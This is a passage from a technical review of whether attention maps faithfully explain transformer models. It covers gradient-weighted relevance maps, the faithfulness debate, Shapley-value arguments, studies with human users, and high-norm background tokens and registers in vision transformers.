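$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_{\text{heads}}\Big[\big(\nabla A^{(\ell)} \odot R^{(\ell)}\big)^{+}\Big], \qquad C = \bar A^{(L)}\cdots\bar A^{(1)}$$

where $\nabla A^{(\ell)}$ is the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the layer's attention weights, $R^{(\ell)}$ is their relevance, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero. The gradient ties the map to a class. Removing the negatives keeps evidence against the class from being mistaken for evidence in its favour. The mean over heads comes only after this weighting, so a head that has no bearing on the class adds little to the map, whereas rollout counts every head equally. The identity matrix and the multiplication over layers do the same work as in rollout, accounting for the skip connections and the mixing of tokens.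 The finished map is the CLS row of $C$ without its own entry, laid out as a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged to the size of the image.

Chefer and colleagues found that ordinary LRP gave nearly the same map whichever class the relevance started from, so the gradient is still needed.

### Tests with masked pixels and object outlines

Chefer and colleagues ran perturbation tests on ViT-Base with ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They masked between 10% and 90% of the pixels, starting with either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring ones, and measured the area under the accuracy curve.

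They also tested how well each map outlined the object, using 4,276 images from 445 categories with known outlines. The table includes mean intersection over union (mIoU), which measures overlap as Jaccard similarity averaged over object and background.

The five baselines were rollout, the last layer's raw attention, Grad-CAM, LRP and partial LRP. Grad-CAM, a method for convolutional networks that weights a layer's feature maps by gradients, was adapted to the last attention layer. LRP traces relevance back to the pixels, while partial LRP stops at the last layer's attention weights. All figures are percentages, and the masking figures use maps for the predicted class.

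| Method | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Object overlap, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| LRP | 41.94 | 43.49 | 32.89 |
| Partial LRP | 19.64 | 50.49 | 57.94 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |

The full method did best on every measure, but raw attention clearly beat Grad-CAM and LRP, the two baselines that make no special use of attention or had to be adapted to it. The comparison includes no random ordering of pixels, but LRP gives a rough idea of how one would score, because masking its highest-ranked pixels had almost the same effect as masking its lowest-ranked ones. By that standard, raw attention contains a good deal of information about which pixels matter.

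How much the full method improves on rollout depends on the test. When the lowest scores are masked first, rollout accounts for 7.6 of the 8.6 points by which the full method beats raw attention. When the highest scores are masked first, it accounts for 3.9 of 7.0. The relevance and the gradient therefore matter more for finding the decisive pixels than for finding the dispensable ones. Chefer and colleagues use "by a large margin" to describe their results in both tests, which is generous for the one-point lead over rollout in the first.

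They also removed parts of the method one at a time. Replacing the gradient with the attention weight raised the area for highest-first masking, where lower is better, from 17.03 to 18.23. Using only the last layer, without multiplying over the others, raised it to 18.01. The choice of layer mattered more than either change. A map from the second layer alone scored 27.33, worse than raw attention from the last layer.

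These experiments provide little evidence about the class objection. Chefer and colleagues also made maps for the correct class instead of the predicted one, which improved their method's scores to 16.04 and 55.04 and left those of LRP practically unchanged. A ViT of this size classifies roughly four images in five correctly, and for those the two maps are identical, so the gain of about one point must come from the remaining images. The clearest test is a photograph that contains objects of two classes, but Chefer and colleagues give only examples of this. In these, their method marks a different object for each class, Grad-CAM also produces different but less convincing maps, and the other methods highlight much the same regions for both classes.

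The outline test is also limited because a classifier may recognise a bird by its beak or by the branch it sits on. High overlap with the bird's outline is therefore better evidence that a map is plausible than that it is faithful. Chefer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on whether an explanation should cover the whole object or only the places that caused the label, but they set out to improve results on accepted benchmarks rather than to settle the question.

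Their experiment on text shows that an explanation's faithfulness to the model can differ from its agreement with human judgment. They applied the methods to BERT on film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported the verdict, and their method matched the marked words best. But they point out that partial LRP gained an advantage by highlighting positive and negative words alike, because the annotators had marked whole sentences, including words that were evidence against the class. BERT also split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and their method assigned the two halves to opposite classes, which may well be faithful to the model but would puzzle most readers.

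### Connections to the 2019 dispute

Of these papers, only Abnar and Zuidema's takes up the dispute directly. They cite Jain and Wallace for the claim that it is wrong to equate attention with explanation. They also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter, along with Vashishth and colleagues, for the view that attention can still offer plausible and meaningful interpretations. They say the nearly uniform attention weights in their model's higher layers are consistent with Serrano and Smith's results.

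Dosovitskiy and colleagues cite Abnar and Zuidema for rollout but none of the papers on either side of the dispute. Caron and colleagues cite neither rollout nor the dispute. Chefer and colleagues cite rollout and the captioning system of Xu and colleagues but not the dispute, although the film reviews in their text experiment come from ERASER, a benchmark that Jain and Wallace helped to create. Chefer and colleagues seem to have reached similar objections largely on their own, by asking what a transformer computes besides attention.

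The two lines of work agree that attention weights alone are not enough, but differ over how much attention contributes when combined with other quantities. In Serrano and Smith's models with an encoder, the gradient alone usually ranked vectors better than attention did, and multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often improved the ranking only a little. Chefer and colleagues did not test the gradient without the relevance, so their experiments cannot show how much of the success depends on the attention weights. They do show that a map built from attention can be considerably more useful than attention itself.

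Later work has not settled how much to correct. *GMAR* (2025) keeps rollout and uses gradients to weight the heads. *AtMan* (2023) repeats the criticism that rollout ignores the model's output. But *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses plain rollout for a ViT because it stays closer than gradient methods to the route that information takes through the network, though the paper grants that rollout does not distinguish between classes. That is a reasonable choice for studying how a ViT gathers information from an image. An inspector who needs to know why the model called a part defective needs a class-specific measure of effect on the output, such as the gradient. Researchers have since extended such corrections to models that combine images and text, and other groups have tested them independently.

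## Whether an explanation must be faithful or only convincing

The first disagreement in the 2019 dispute was over what a heatmap must do to count as an explanation. Jain and Wallace required it to be faithful, and Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this requirement excludes explanations that are merely plausible. Vision researchers have often tested both properties together, measuring faithfulness by masking pixels and plausibility by comparing heatmaps with the outlines of objects.

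Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to confuse convincing explanations with faithful ones. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because it gives the judge no reason to doubt it. They also reject scoring explanations against human labels, because a faithful explanation has to account for the model's wrong predictions too.

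### What the tests of faithfulness assume

Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare a heatmap with it, so every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the literature, which they describe but do not defend.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, an explanation method fails if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models to reveal this kind of failure. The assumption is doubtful as a general claim, because two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, and faithful explanations of them would differ.

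The prediction assumption applies the same idea to a single model, which should reason similarly whenever it makes similar decisions on similar inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights under this assumption because the search found different attention maps that gave nearly the same output for the same text. The search fits the assumption only loosely, since the model itself had produced only one of those maps.

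Heatmaps and erasure tests depend on the linearity assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each contributes independently. Language often violates this assumption. Suppose a model scores "good" at +2, "not" at 0 and "not good" at −2. If each word contributed independently, "not good" would score +2.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect any method to fail a strict test somewhere, because an explanation is simpler than the model and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. A single verdict on attention, for example, would hide the difference Jain and Wallace found between the positive and negative diabetes notes.

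They left the measure for others to work out. Two years later, Bibal and colleagues still listed how to evaluate faithfulness as an open question. They also found that contributors to the dispute often tested one or two tasks of their own choice, with different architectures, and did not always cite one another. Some apparent contradictions may therefore come from the choice of model.

### Why not use a saliency method?

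Researchers who want a faithful ranking of the inputs already have methods designed to produce one. Bastings and Filippova observe that papers on attention seldom name the intended user of an explanation, but usually imply a model developer who wants to know which tokens mattered most to a prediction. For that user and goal, they see no good argument for using attention. Saliency methods typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one point in it. They find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves, which take one line of code and one backward pass to compute.

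They also distinguish sensitivity from saliency. In a model with output $3x$, the gradient is 3 whatever the input, so the model is always sensitive to $x$. But if $x = 0$, the input contributes nothing, and multiplying the gradient by the input correctly gives 0. Jain and Wallace's measure is closer to saliency than its name suggests, because they took the derivative at an entry whose value was 1, so multiplying the gradient by the input would not change it.

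Bibal and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that a model learns attention anyway to improve its performance, so it would be useful if the weights also explained its predictions without additional tools. This reply is weak when the additional tool takes one line of code. The second is that the dispute has prompted researchers to build models with more faithful attention.

A better reply is that saliency methods need testing too. In the experiments, they agreed poorly with one another in DistilBERT, and two of them did worse than raw attention in the masking tests on a ViT. Bastings and Filippova concede part of this. They endorse no particular method and warn that deleting words can change a prediction simply because the damaged text is unlike the training data.

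They also report a broader objection from Grimsley and colleagues, that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change the attention in a network while keeping everything else the same. This seems too strong for models with a single attention layer. Serrano and Smith changed that layer's attention weights without changing the encoder's vectors, which is enough to find out what the layer contributes.

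### Attention and Shapley values

Another approach is to write down what a fair division of credit must satisfy and ask whether attention satisfies it. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are tokens, and the payoff $v$ is some property of the prediction, such as the model's confidence. A token's value is what it adds to the payoff on joining the tokens already present, averaged over all $n!$ orders $R$ in which the $n$ tokens could join:

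$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_R)\big]$$

$P_R$ is the set of tokens that come before token $i$ in the order $R$. In a review where either "waste" or "dreadful" is enough for a negative verdict, removing one of them leaves the verdict unchanged, so leave-one-out importance is zero for both. If the payoff is 1 for a negative verdict and 0 otherwise, the word added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

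Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, treat the conditions behind Shapley values as axioms of faithful explanation, including the condition that a token that never changes the payoff must get no credit. They argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values if a network attends to some tokens more than others. When a token is removed, its attention goes to the remaining tokens, so the total does not fall by the amount that token had received. Attention rollout fails for the same reason. Attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes, gives Shapley values according to their proof, provided that the tokens come from one layer and the payoff is the total flow. They also reject leave-one-out importance, although it equals the Shapley value whenever the tokens' contributions add up.

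Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that the proof linking attention flow to Shapley values has a gap. The proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, but two tokens can depend on the same limited capacity further on. If each can send 0.5 to a third token that can pass on only 0.5, the calculation may credit all the flow to one and none to the other, although they are interchangeable. Metzger and colleagues instead calculate the flow for each token separately and define the payoff as the sum of the results. They rightly call the resulting link to Shapley values trivial, since the same step would turn any list of scores into Shapley values, including raw attention weights.

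Both versions use flow as the payoff, rather than the model's prediction. In a ViT that classifies from the CLS token, the weights in the CLS row sum to 1, so the total flow into the final CLS token is 1 for every image, however confident the network is. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's claim that total flow reflects the model's confidence therefore cannot hold for such a ViT.

### Whether heatmaps help people

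A heatmap could still help people if it showed them when to distrust a model. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested this with 180 people from a university psychology pool, none of whom had a background in computer vision. They randomly assigned the participants to nine groups. Every group saw images with labels from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained to identify birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, a different kind for each group.

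Akula and Zhu then measured how well participants could predict when the network would be correct. Justified positive trust is the share of the network's correct predictions that a participant expected to be correct, and justified negative trust is the share of its errors that the participant expected. Reliance combines the two. None of these measures differed significantly between the five groups that saw heatmaps and the group that saw no explanations. Two other kinds of explanation did significantly better: TCAV, which scores the influence of concepts such as stripes, and explanations that show what change to the image would have changed the label. Participants rated the usefulness of the heatmaps at 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three alternatives.

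Despite its title, the study did not test attention weights, because VGG-16 has none. The heatmaps came from CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP and SmoothGrad, which Akula and Zhu call attention-based because they highlight regions of the image. LRP and SmoothGrad are the kind of saliency method that Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention, so the results count against those methods, at least for lay users. Akula and Zhu give no figures for trust or reliance, and with about 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *CX-ToM* (2021), from the same research group, reports a similar result with 120 participants, in a comparison meant to show the advantages of the group's own explanation system.

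Better evidence comes from visual question answering, where a model answers questions about images. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, used a model with real attention weights and recruited 280 online workers. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. Attention maps made no significant difference to accuracy on either task. Showing workers what the model had done on 50 practice images raised their accuracy from about 63% to about 76% on the first task and from 21% to 51% on the second.

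Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, found that attention maps did not help people predict whether a transformer would answer correctly. People's predictions were right 57.18% of the time without the maps and 56.87% of the time with them. The researchers attributed this to people's tendency to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, even though the maps matched where people look almost equally well for right and wrong answers, with rank correlations of 0.32 and 0.31. In one example, the model attended to a dump truck but called it a pickup.

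Making maps more human-like did not solve this. When Ray and colleagues trained a network to produce maps that matched where people look, the correlations with human maps rose to 0.57 for right answers and 0.54 for wrong ones. Such similar correlations are a reason for caution about supervised attention, which trains a model's attention weights to match human highlighting and which Bibal and colleagues recommend where users need plausible explanations. A model's maps can also resemble human ones to the same degree after the way it decides has changed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared an ordinary ViT with one trained to align with people. The training greatly changed the gradient maps, but the rollout maps correlated with human ones at 0.393 without it and 0.38 with it.

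Ray and colleagues also showed that an unfaithful map can be helpful. They scored maps by how well their similarity to human attention distinguished right answers from wrong ones. A fixed bright spot in the centre of every image scored 2.35, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary attention maps. A map that kept the spot in the centre when a second network predicted that the answer would be right, and was random otherwise, scored 14.51. This map works much like Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical system that highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong.

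In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) found that explanations did help people predict a system's accuracy, especially when the system was wrong. However, the explanations were multimodal, so the benefit may not have come from attention maps.

### Debugging, audit and reassurance

A developer who wants to know why a model makes a certain error needs a faithful map, but the map can be imperfect because the developer can check each suspicion by changing the input and running the model again. An auditor may not have the access to do this, and the company under audit may prefer a map that makes its model look good. An audit therefore needs maps that stay faithful even when someone deliberately tries to manipulate them, especially since researchers have trained biased models whose attention maps misled people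 into thinking the models were fair.

Other uses do not need faithfulness. Bastings and Filippova cite a study in which attention trained on human highlighting helped people finish a task faster. If someone uses a heatmap to find the relevant passage, then reads it and makes the decision themselves, it matters little whether the model relied on that passage.

Reassurance is the riskiest use of an attention map because the map only has to be convincing. Chaszczewicz cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as "a means to justify their clinical decision-making". A map can justify a doctor's confidence only if it looks different for right and wrong predictions, and Ray and colleagues' attention maps hardly differed between the two.

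A model's predicted probability may serve this purpose better. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, had five medical experts each sort 200 research articles by type of study, with help from a transformer. The experts rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words at about 3 out of 5 at best, and that of the predicted probability above 4. Ratings for the words also depended on how the attention weights were displayed. For systematic reviews, they averaged 2.58 for background shading and 1.75 for bars under the words. Five people are too few to settle the matter, and their ratings don't measure whether the help made them more accurate. But a hospital can check a probability by counting how often predictions made at 90% turn out to be right, without knowing how the model reached them.

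## Whether a token inside the model still stands for its image patch

Jain and Wallace suspected that attention weights mislead in recurrent models because the encoder has already mixed information across words. In ViT-Base, the tokens in a last-layer attention map have already exchanged information in 11 earlier layers. Most tokens seem to keep some connection to their own patch, though its strength depends on how the network was trained. In many models, a few tokens largely lose this connection, and these are often the brightest in the map.

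### How well tokens keep their place

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared single tokens in a ViT's final block with the image patches at every location. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes two descriptions of the same images and checks whether they agree on which images are alike. If $X$ and $Y$ have one row of numbers per image, with the column means subtracted, the linear form is

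$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\operatorname{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

$XX^{\top}$ contains the similarity of every pair of images, computed from $X$. CKA is 1 if both descriptions give the same pattern of similarities and 0 if the patterns are unrelated.

Tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to the patch at their own location. Tokens from the edge also resembled other edge patches. The final features of a ResNet, a standard convolutional network, were much less localised, so self-attention does not necessarily scramble the layout of an image.

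Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens were far less localised in a ViT trained without a CLS token, which classifies from the average of its patch tokens, than in a ViT with one. In the ViT without a CLS token, a classifier trained on one token from the highest layers did about as well as one trained on all of them pooled, which suggests that every token had come to describe the whole image. In the ViT with a CLS token, classifiers trained on single patch tokens did poorly. Average pooling sends every patch token to the output, so it probably pushes each of them towards the image's label, whereas a CLS token gives the network a separate place for that information.

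Raghu and colleagues trace the localisation to the skip connections. In the first half of the network, the CLS token passes mostly through the skip connections while attention and the feed-forward layers change the patch tokens. In the second half, this reverses. The gradient of a token with respect to the image depends strongly on the token's own patch. This dependence is much weaker in the attention output, before the skip connection adds the old token back.

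These results give some reassurance about last-layer maps from a ViT with a CLS token. However, a token can resemble its own patch more than any other and still contain a good deal of information from other patches, just as the LSTM's vector at "waste" can contain information from other words.

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022), by contrast, concludes that the last layer works like average pooling and leaves all tokens with roughly the same information. Classifying from one patch token at a time still gave the right label for 75.75% of validation images on average, and 80.16% with the best patch. Even if the conclusion is right, it would undermine a map of the last layer's attention weights less than a map of the tokens' output vectors, because the weights apply to the tokens that enter the layer, before this final mixing.

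Models also differ in how accurately a token's position can be predicted from the token itself. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position in the patch grid. For ordinary tokens from the largest model of DINOv2, the successor to DINO, the classifier was exactly right 45.48% of the time, with an average error of 0.67 patches. For a medium-sized DeiT-III model, which learns from labels, it was right only 7.53% of the time. Its average error was 4.29 patches, not much better than the 5.35 from always guessing the centre. This is weaker evidence of mixing than it looks, because a token could lose information about its position and still describe its patch.

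Baxevanakis and colleagues credit DINOv2's better scores to iBOT, the part of its training where the network predicts another network's output for hidden patches. But the models they compared also differ in many other ways. Weng, Liu and colleagues trained matched pairs of models with and without iBOT in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026). They cropped part of an image and checked whether the crop's tokens matched tokens from the right area of the full image. In the two smaller model sizes, iBOT made this matching substantially worse but left the tokens' information about colour and texture largely intact. In the two larger sizes, it preserved or improved the matching but made colour and texture harder to recover from the last layer. A token may therefore still identify the right place in the image while losing details of its colour and texture.

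### Weight multiplied by length

Even a token that represents its patch perfectly may contribute little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of an attention head as a sum of transformed vectors:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

One measure of a token's contribution is $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$, its attention weight times the length (norm) of its transformed vector. The transformation $f$ applies the matrix that produces the value vector, then the head's share of the matrix that combines the heads. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 3 contributes 0.3. The second token contributes five times as much, although a heatmap of the attention weights would show it as far less important.

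They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. The standard deviation of the vector lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so the weight alone was a tolerable guide for most tokens. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The clearest exception was the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. BERT gives it very large weights, but its vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for this token and −0.06 for ordinary words.

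Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to collect. A head's weights must add up to 1, so it cannot attend to nothing, but it can put most of its weight on a token whose vector is close to zero.

Using a vector's length accounts for its size but not its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, and a long vector may have no effect on the class in question. A map based on lengths is also the same for every class, like raw attention. Kobayashi and colleagues tested only text models, but background patches in vision transformers resemble the separator token in that they can receive large attention weights that have little to do with their own content.

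### High-norm tokens in the background

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed the problem through LOST, an algorithm that uses a ViT's internal features to find objects without labels. LOST worked well with DINO but poorly with DINOv2, although DINOv2 was better at other tasks that require detail. DINOv2's attention maps had isolated bright spots, often in plain background, as did those of DeiT-III and of OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Of the models they examined, only the original DINO had clean maps.

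"Vision Transformers Need Registers" reports that the tokens at these spots had unusually long output vectors. In the largest DINOv2 model, with 40 layers, most patch tokens had a norm (vector length) between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens began to stand out around layer 15 and appeared only after a third of the training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

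To see where high-norm tokens occur, Darcet and colleagues compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first layer. The tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as those in a uniform background. They were also more common near the image border, probably because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle.

Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models on single tokens to test what each kind contains.

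| Test | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Exact position in the grid (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Average distance from true position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Aircraft model (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Car model (% correct) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

High-norm tokens contain less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. The aircraft in a picture can be identified from one such background token 79.1% of the time, close to the 87.3% for the CLS token. The gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens is surprisingly small on ImageNet, but Baxevanakis and colleagues found a larger one when they repeated the experiment, with 68.33% for high-norm tokens and 50.04% for ordinary ones.

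Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. To give the network somewhere else to do this, they added register tokens to the input. A register starts from learned values, takes part in every layer and is discarded at the end. In new models trained with four registers each, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared and the registers had high norms instead. One register was enough to remove the visible bright spots. Aircraft could be classified from a single register about as accurately as from a high-norm patch token (71.1% against 73.3%).

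The replication supports most of this but qualifies the link between bright spots and high norms. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots in the attention maps that did not match any high-norm token, so filtering tokens by norm would miss them. They also found high-norm tokens in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, so model size alone does not explain these tokens.

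The evidence that high-norm tokens lose information about their position is mixed outside DINOv2. In the base-sized OpenCLIP, a classifier predicted the exact position of high-norm tokens slightly more often than that of ordinary ones (8.19% against 6.76%), though its average error was larger for them. In PVT, a transformer that shrinks its grid in stages, the classifier predicted the position of every high-norm token correctly, perhaps only because these tokens always occur in the same place.

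### What produces them

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms to a few neurons. In the base-sized OpenCLIP, the norms rise after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and the CLS token's large attention weights appear after that. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer were consistently very active at the patch with the highest norm. Jiang and colleagues copied each of these neurons' highest activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron's activation to zero at every other patch. The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen patch, and they could also arrange the high-norm patches in the shape of a heart.

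The bright spot can thus move to a different patch while the photograph stays the same. Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that the token at the new location stops carrying information about its patch. CLIP may misclassify an object that has the name of a different object written on it. Moving the high-norm tokens onto the writing reduced the success rate of such attacks from 50.5% to 7.5%, about as much as blanking out the pixels did.

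It is less clear what the tokens do for the network. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes their activations as relatively stable across images and compares them to a fixed bias that steadies the attention weights. That seems to conflict with their usefulness for recognising aircraft. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offer a way to reconcile the two. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the register with the highest norm looked almost constant, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few very large entries dominate that figure. The rescaling step before self-attention shrinks those entries, and the rest can still vary with the image.

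Because of the same rescaling, a high norm at the output does not imply a long value vector. In OpenCLIP, the high-norm patches may have short ones. Darcet and colleagues observed that the spots were visible in the model's queries and keys but not in its values, as if the value matrix mapped them to zero. If so, these patches resemble BERT's separator token, which receives large attention weights but contributes little.

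These tokens may still matter to the result. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the neurons responsible for them instead of moving the neurons' activity, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. This may be because the tokens absorb attention weight. If such a token has a weight of 0.8 and contributes nothing, removing it and rescaling the other weights multiplies every other contribution by five.

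Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the high norms are a late symptom of a more general tendency, which they call lazy aggregation. Labels apply to the whole image and attention connects all patches, so information about the object spreads into the more numerous background tokens early in training. For each image, they took the patch token most similar to the CLS token's output and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in only 42.7% of images for a ViT, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet, where the average of the features replaced the CLS token. Adding registers to the ViT hardly changed this (41.5%), and DINO, which has no high-norm tokens, scored 45.3%.

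Removing more than half of the image's patches, starting with those whose tokens were most similar to the CLS output, did not reduce accuracy. The network therefore does not need the pixels of the patches whose tokens most resemble its summary of the image. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention in every layer to small windows, the share inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8% in a small ViT, while accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. This supports their account of how the information spreads, but it does not show that attention maps are wrong in the same proportion, because similarity to the CLS output is not an attention weight. Baxevanakis and colleagues still consider the origin of the high norms an open question.

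### Moving them out of the image

Retraining a large model just to add registers takes a lot of compute. Jiang and colleagues avoided retraining by appending one blank token to an existing model and moving the high-norm activity into it. The table shows their results for a large DINOv2 model. Object discovery is the percentage of images in which LOST located an object correctly, and the last two rows compare the CLS attention map with the object's outline.

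| | Original | Trained registers | Blank token added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 86.3 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Object discovery, VOC 2007 (%) | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| Overlap with object, mIoU (%) | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Pixels correctly assigned (%) | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 |

The added token recovers nearly all of the improvement in object discovery, but the maps improve much less. The map from the model with trained registers looks clean and assigns more pixels correctly than the original, but it overlaps less with the object. OpenCLIP improves more in overlap, from 34.7% to 40.0%, but hardly at all in object discovery.

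*Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) instead adds registers to a copy of a pretrained model and trains the copy to match the original, without new labels. For models trained from scratch, *DINOv3* (2025) compares registers with two changes to the attention formula in a 7-billion-parameter model. One change, adding a learned vector to the attention output, removed the clear outliers but raised the norms overall. According to *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026), DINOv3 adopted registers after this comparison.

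### When the map is clean but incomplete

Registers take part in attention, but a heatmap over the image cannot show them. Suppose the CLS token gives 0.8 of its weight to the registers and 0.2 to the patches. Software that scales the colours to the brightest patch would draw the same map if the registers had no weight and every patch had five times as much.

Lappe and Giese tested how much this matters in the four sizes of DINOv2 with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. They blocked the last-layer CLS token's attention to either the registers or the patches, and used CKA to compare the resulting output with the normal one. In the two smaller models, the patches alone reproduced the normal output almost perfectly. In the two larger models they no longer did, and in the largest the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one photograph with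 a clean, sensible-looking attention map, the output from the patches had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the normal output, meaning the two were almost unrelated.

That photograph is an extreme case, and the balance between registers and patches varied widely between images. Removing the registers would not solve the problem. In the largest DINOv2 model without registers, the CLS token was already close to its final state before the last layer and reached the output mainly through the skip connection, so a last-layer map of that model shows the source of a small correction. In the smaller models, the CLS token still changes a great deal in the last layer, so the map is better evidence of where the information came from.

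### Reading a bright patch in the background

Suppose a ViT labels a photograph "gull", and its attention map is brightest on an empty patch of sky. The map shows that the CLS token put a large weight on the token at that position. The network may have learned that gulls often appear against the sky. But the token may also contain information about the bird that earlier layers moved there, or its value vector may be so short that it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

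Deleting a token inside the network cannot show whether the model relied on the token's own image patch or on other information stored in the token. If a token at a patch of sky stores information about a bird elsewhere in the image, deleting it could change the label, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the sky was the reason. Covering the patch in the photograph is a better test of whether the pixels mattered. However, high-norm tokens tend to occur where patches look like their neighbours, so covering a large area with one flat colour may create new places for them to form.

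## Whether attention maps find the image regions a model relies on

In text models, Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. For vision transformers, researchers have mostly run perturbation tests, which remove parts of an image in the order a map ranks them. Raw attention maps contain some information about which regions matter, but maps that also use the gradient of a class score generally do much better. The size of the gap and the ranking of the methods vary between studies, partly because blanking out part of an image can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to the map.

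### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the model's score for a class as the experimenter removes more and more of the image, starting with the highest-ranked patches. A smaller area under the curve indicates a better ranking. Suppose a ViT's probability for "gull" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.1, 0 and 0 as the experimenter removes a quarter of the patches at a time. The area is then about 0.24. If the experimenter removes the lowest-ranked patches first, a larger area is better. The probabilities might then be 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, with an area of about 0.66.

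An insertion test starts from an empty canvas and adds patches, highest-ranked first. If the canvas is the same colour as the blanks in the deletion test, this produces the same images, in reverse order, as deleting the lowest-ranked patches first. The areas under the two curves are then equal, so the two tests measure the same thing.

Some researchers subtract the highest-first area from the lowest-first area, which gives 0.42 for the gull. A random ranking scores about zero because its expected curve is the same in both directions. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses this difference to compare attention rollout, which multiplies attention matrices across layers, with three other methods. The experiment zeroed each image's 196 patches one at a time. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.269, LRP 0.340, AGCAM 0.369 and the paper's own method, BiCAM, 0.382. The gap between rollout and the other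 methods was much wider on a two-class test of VOC photographs, where rollout scored 0.148 and the others 0.403 to 0.463.

### When the blanks themselves affect the prediction

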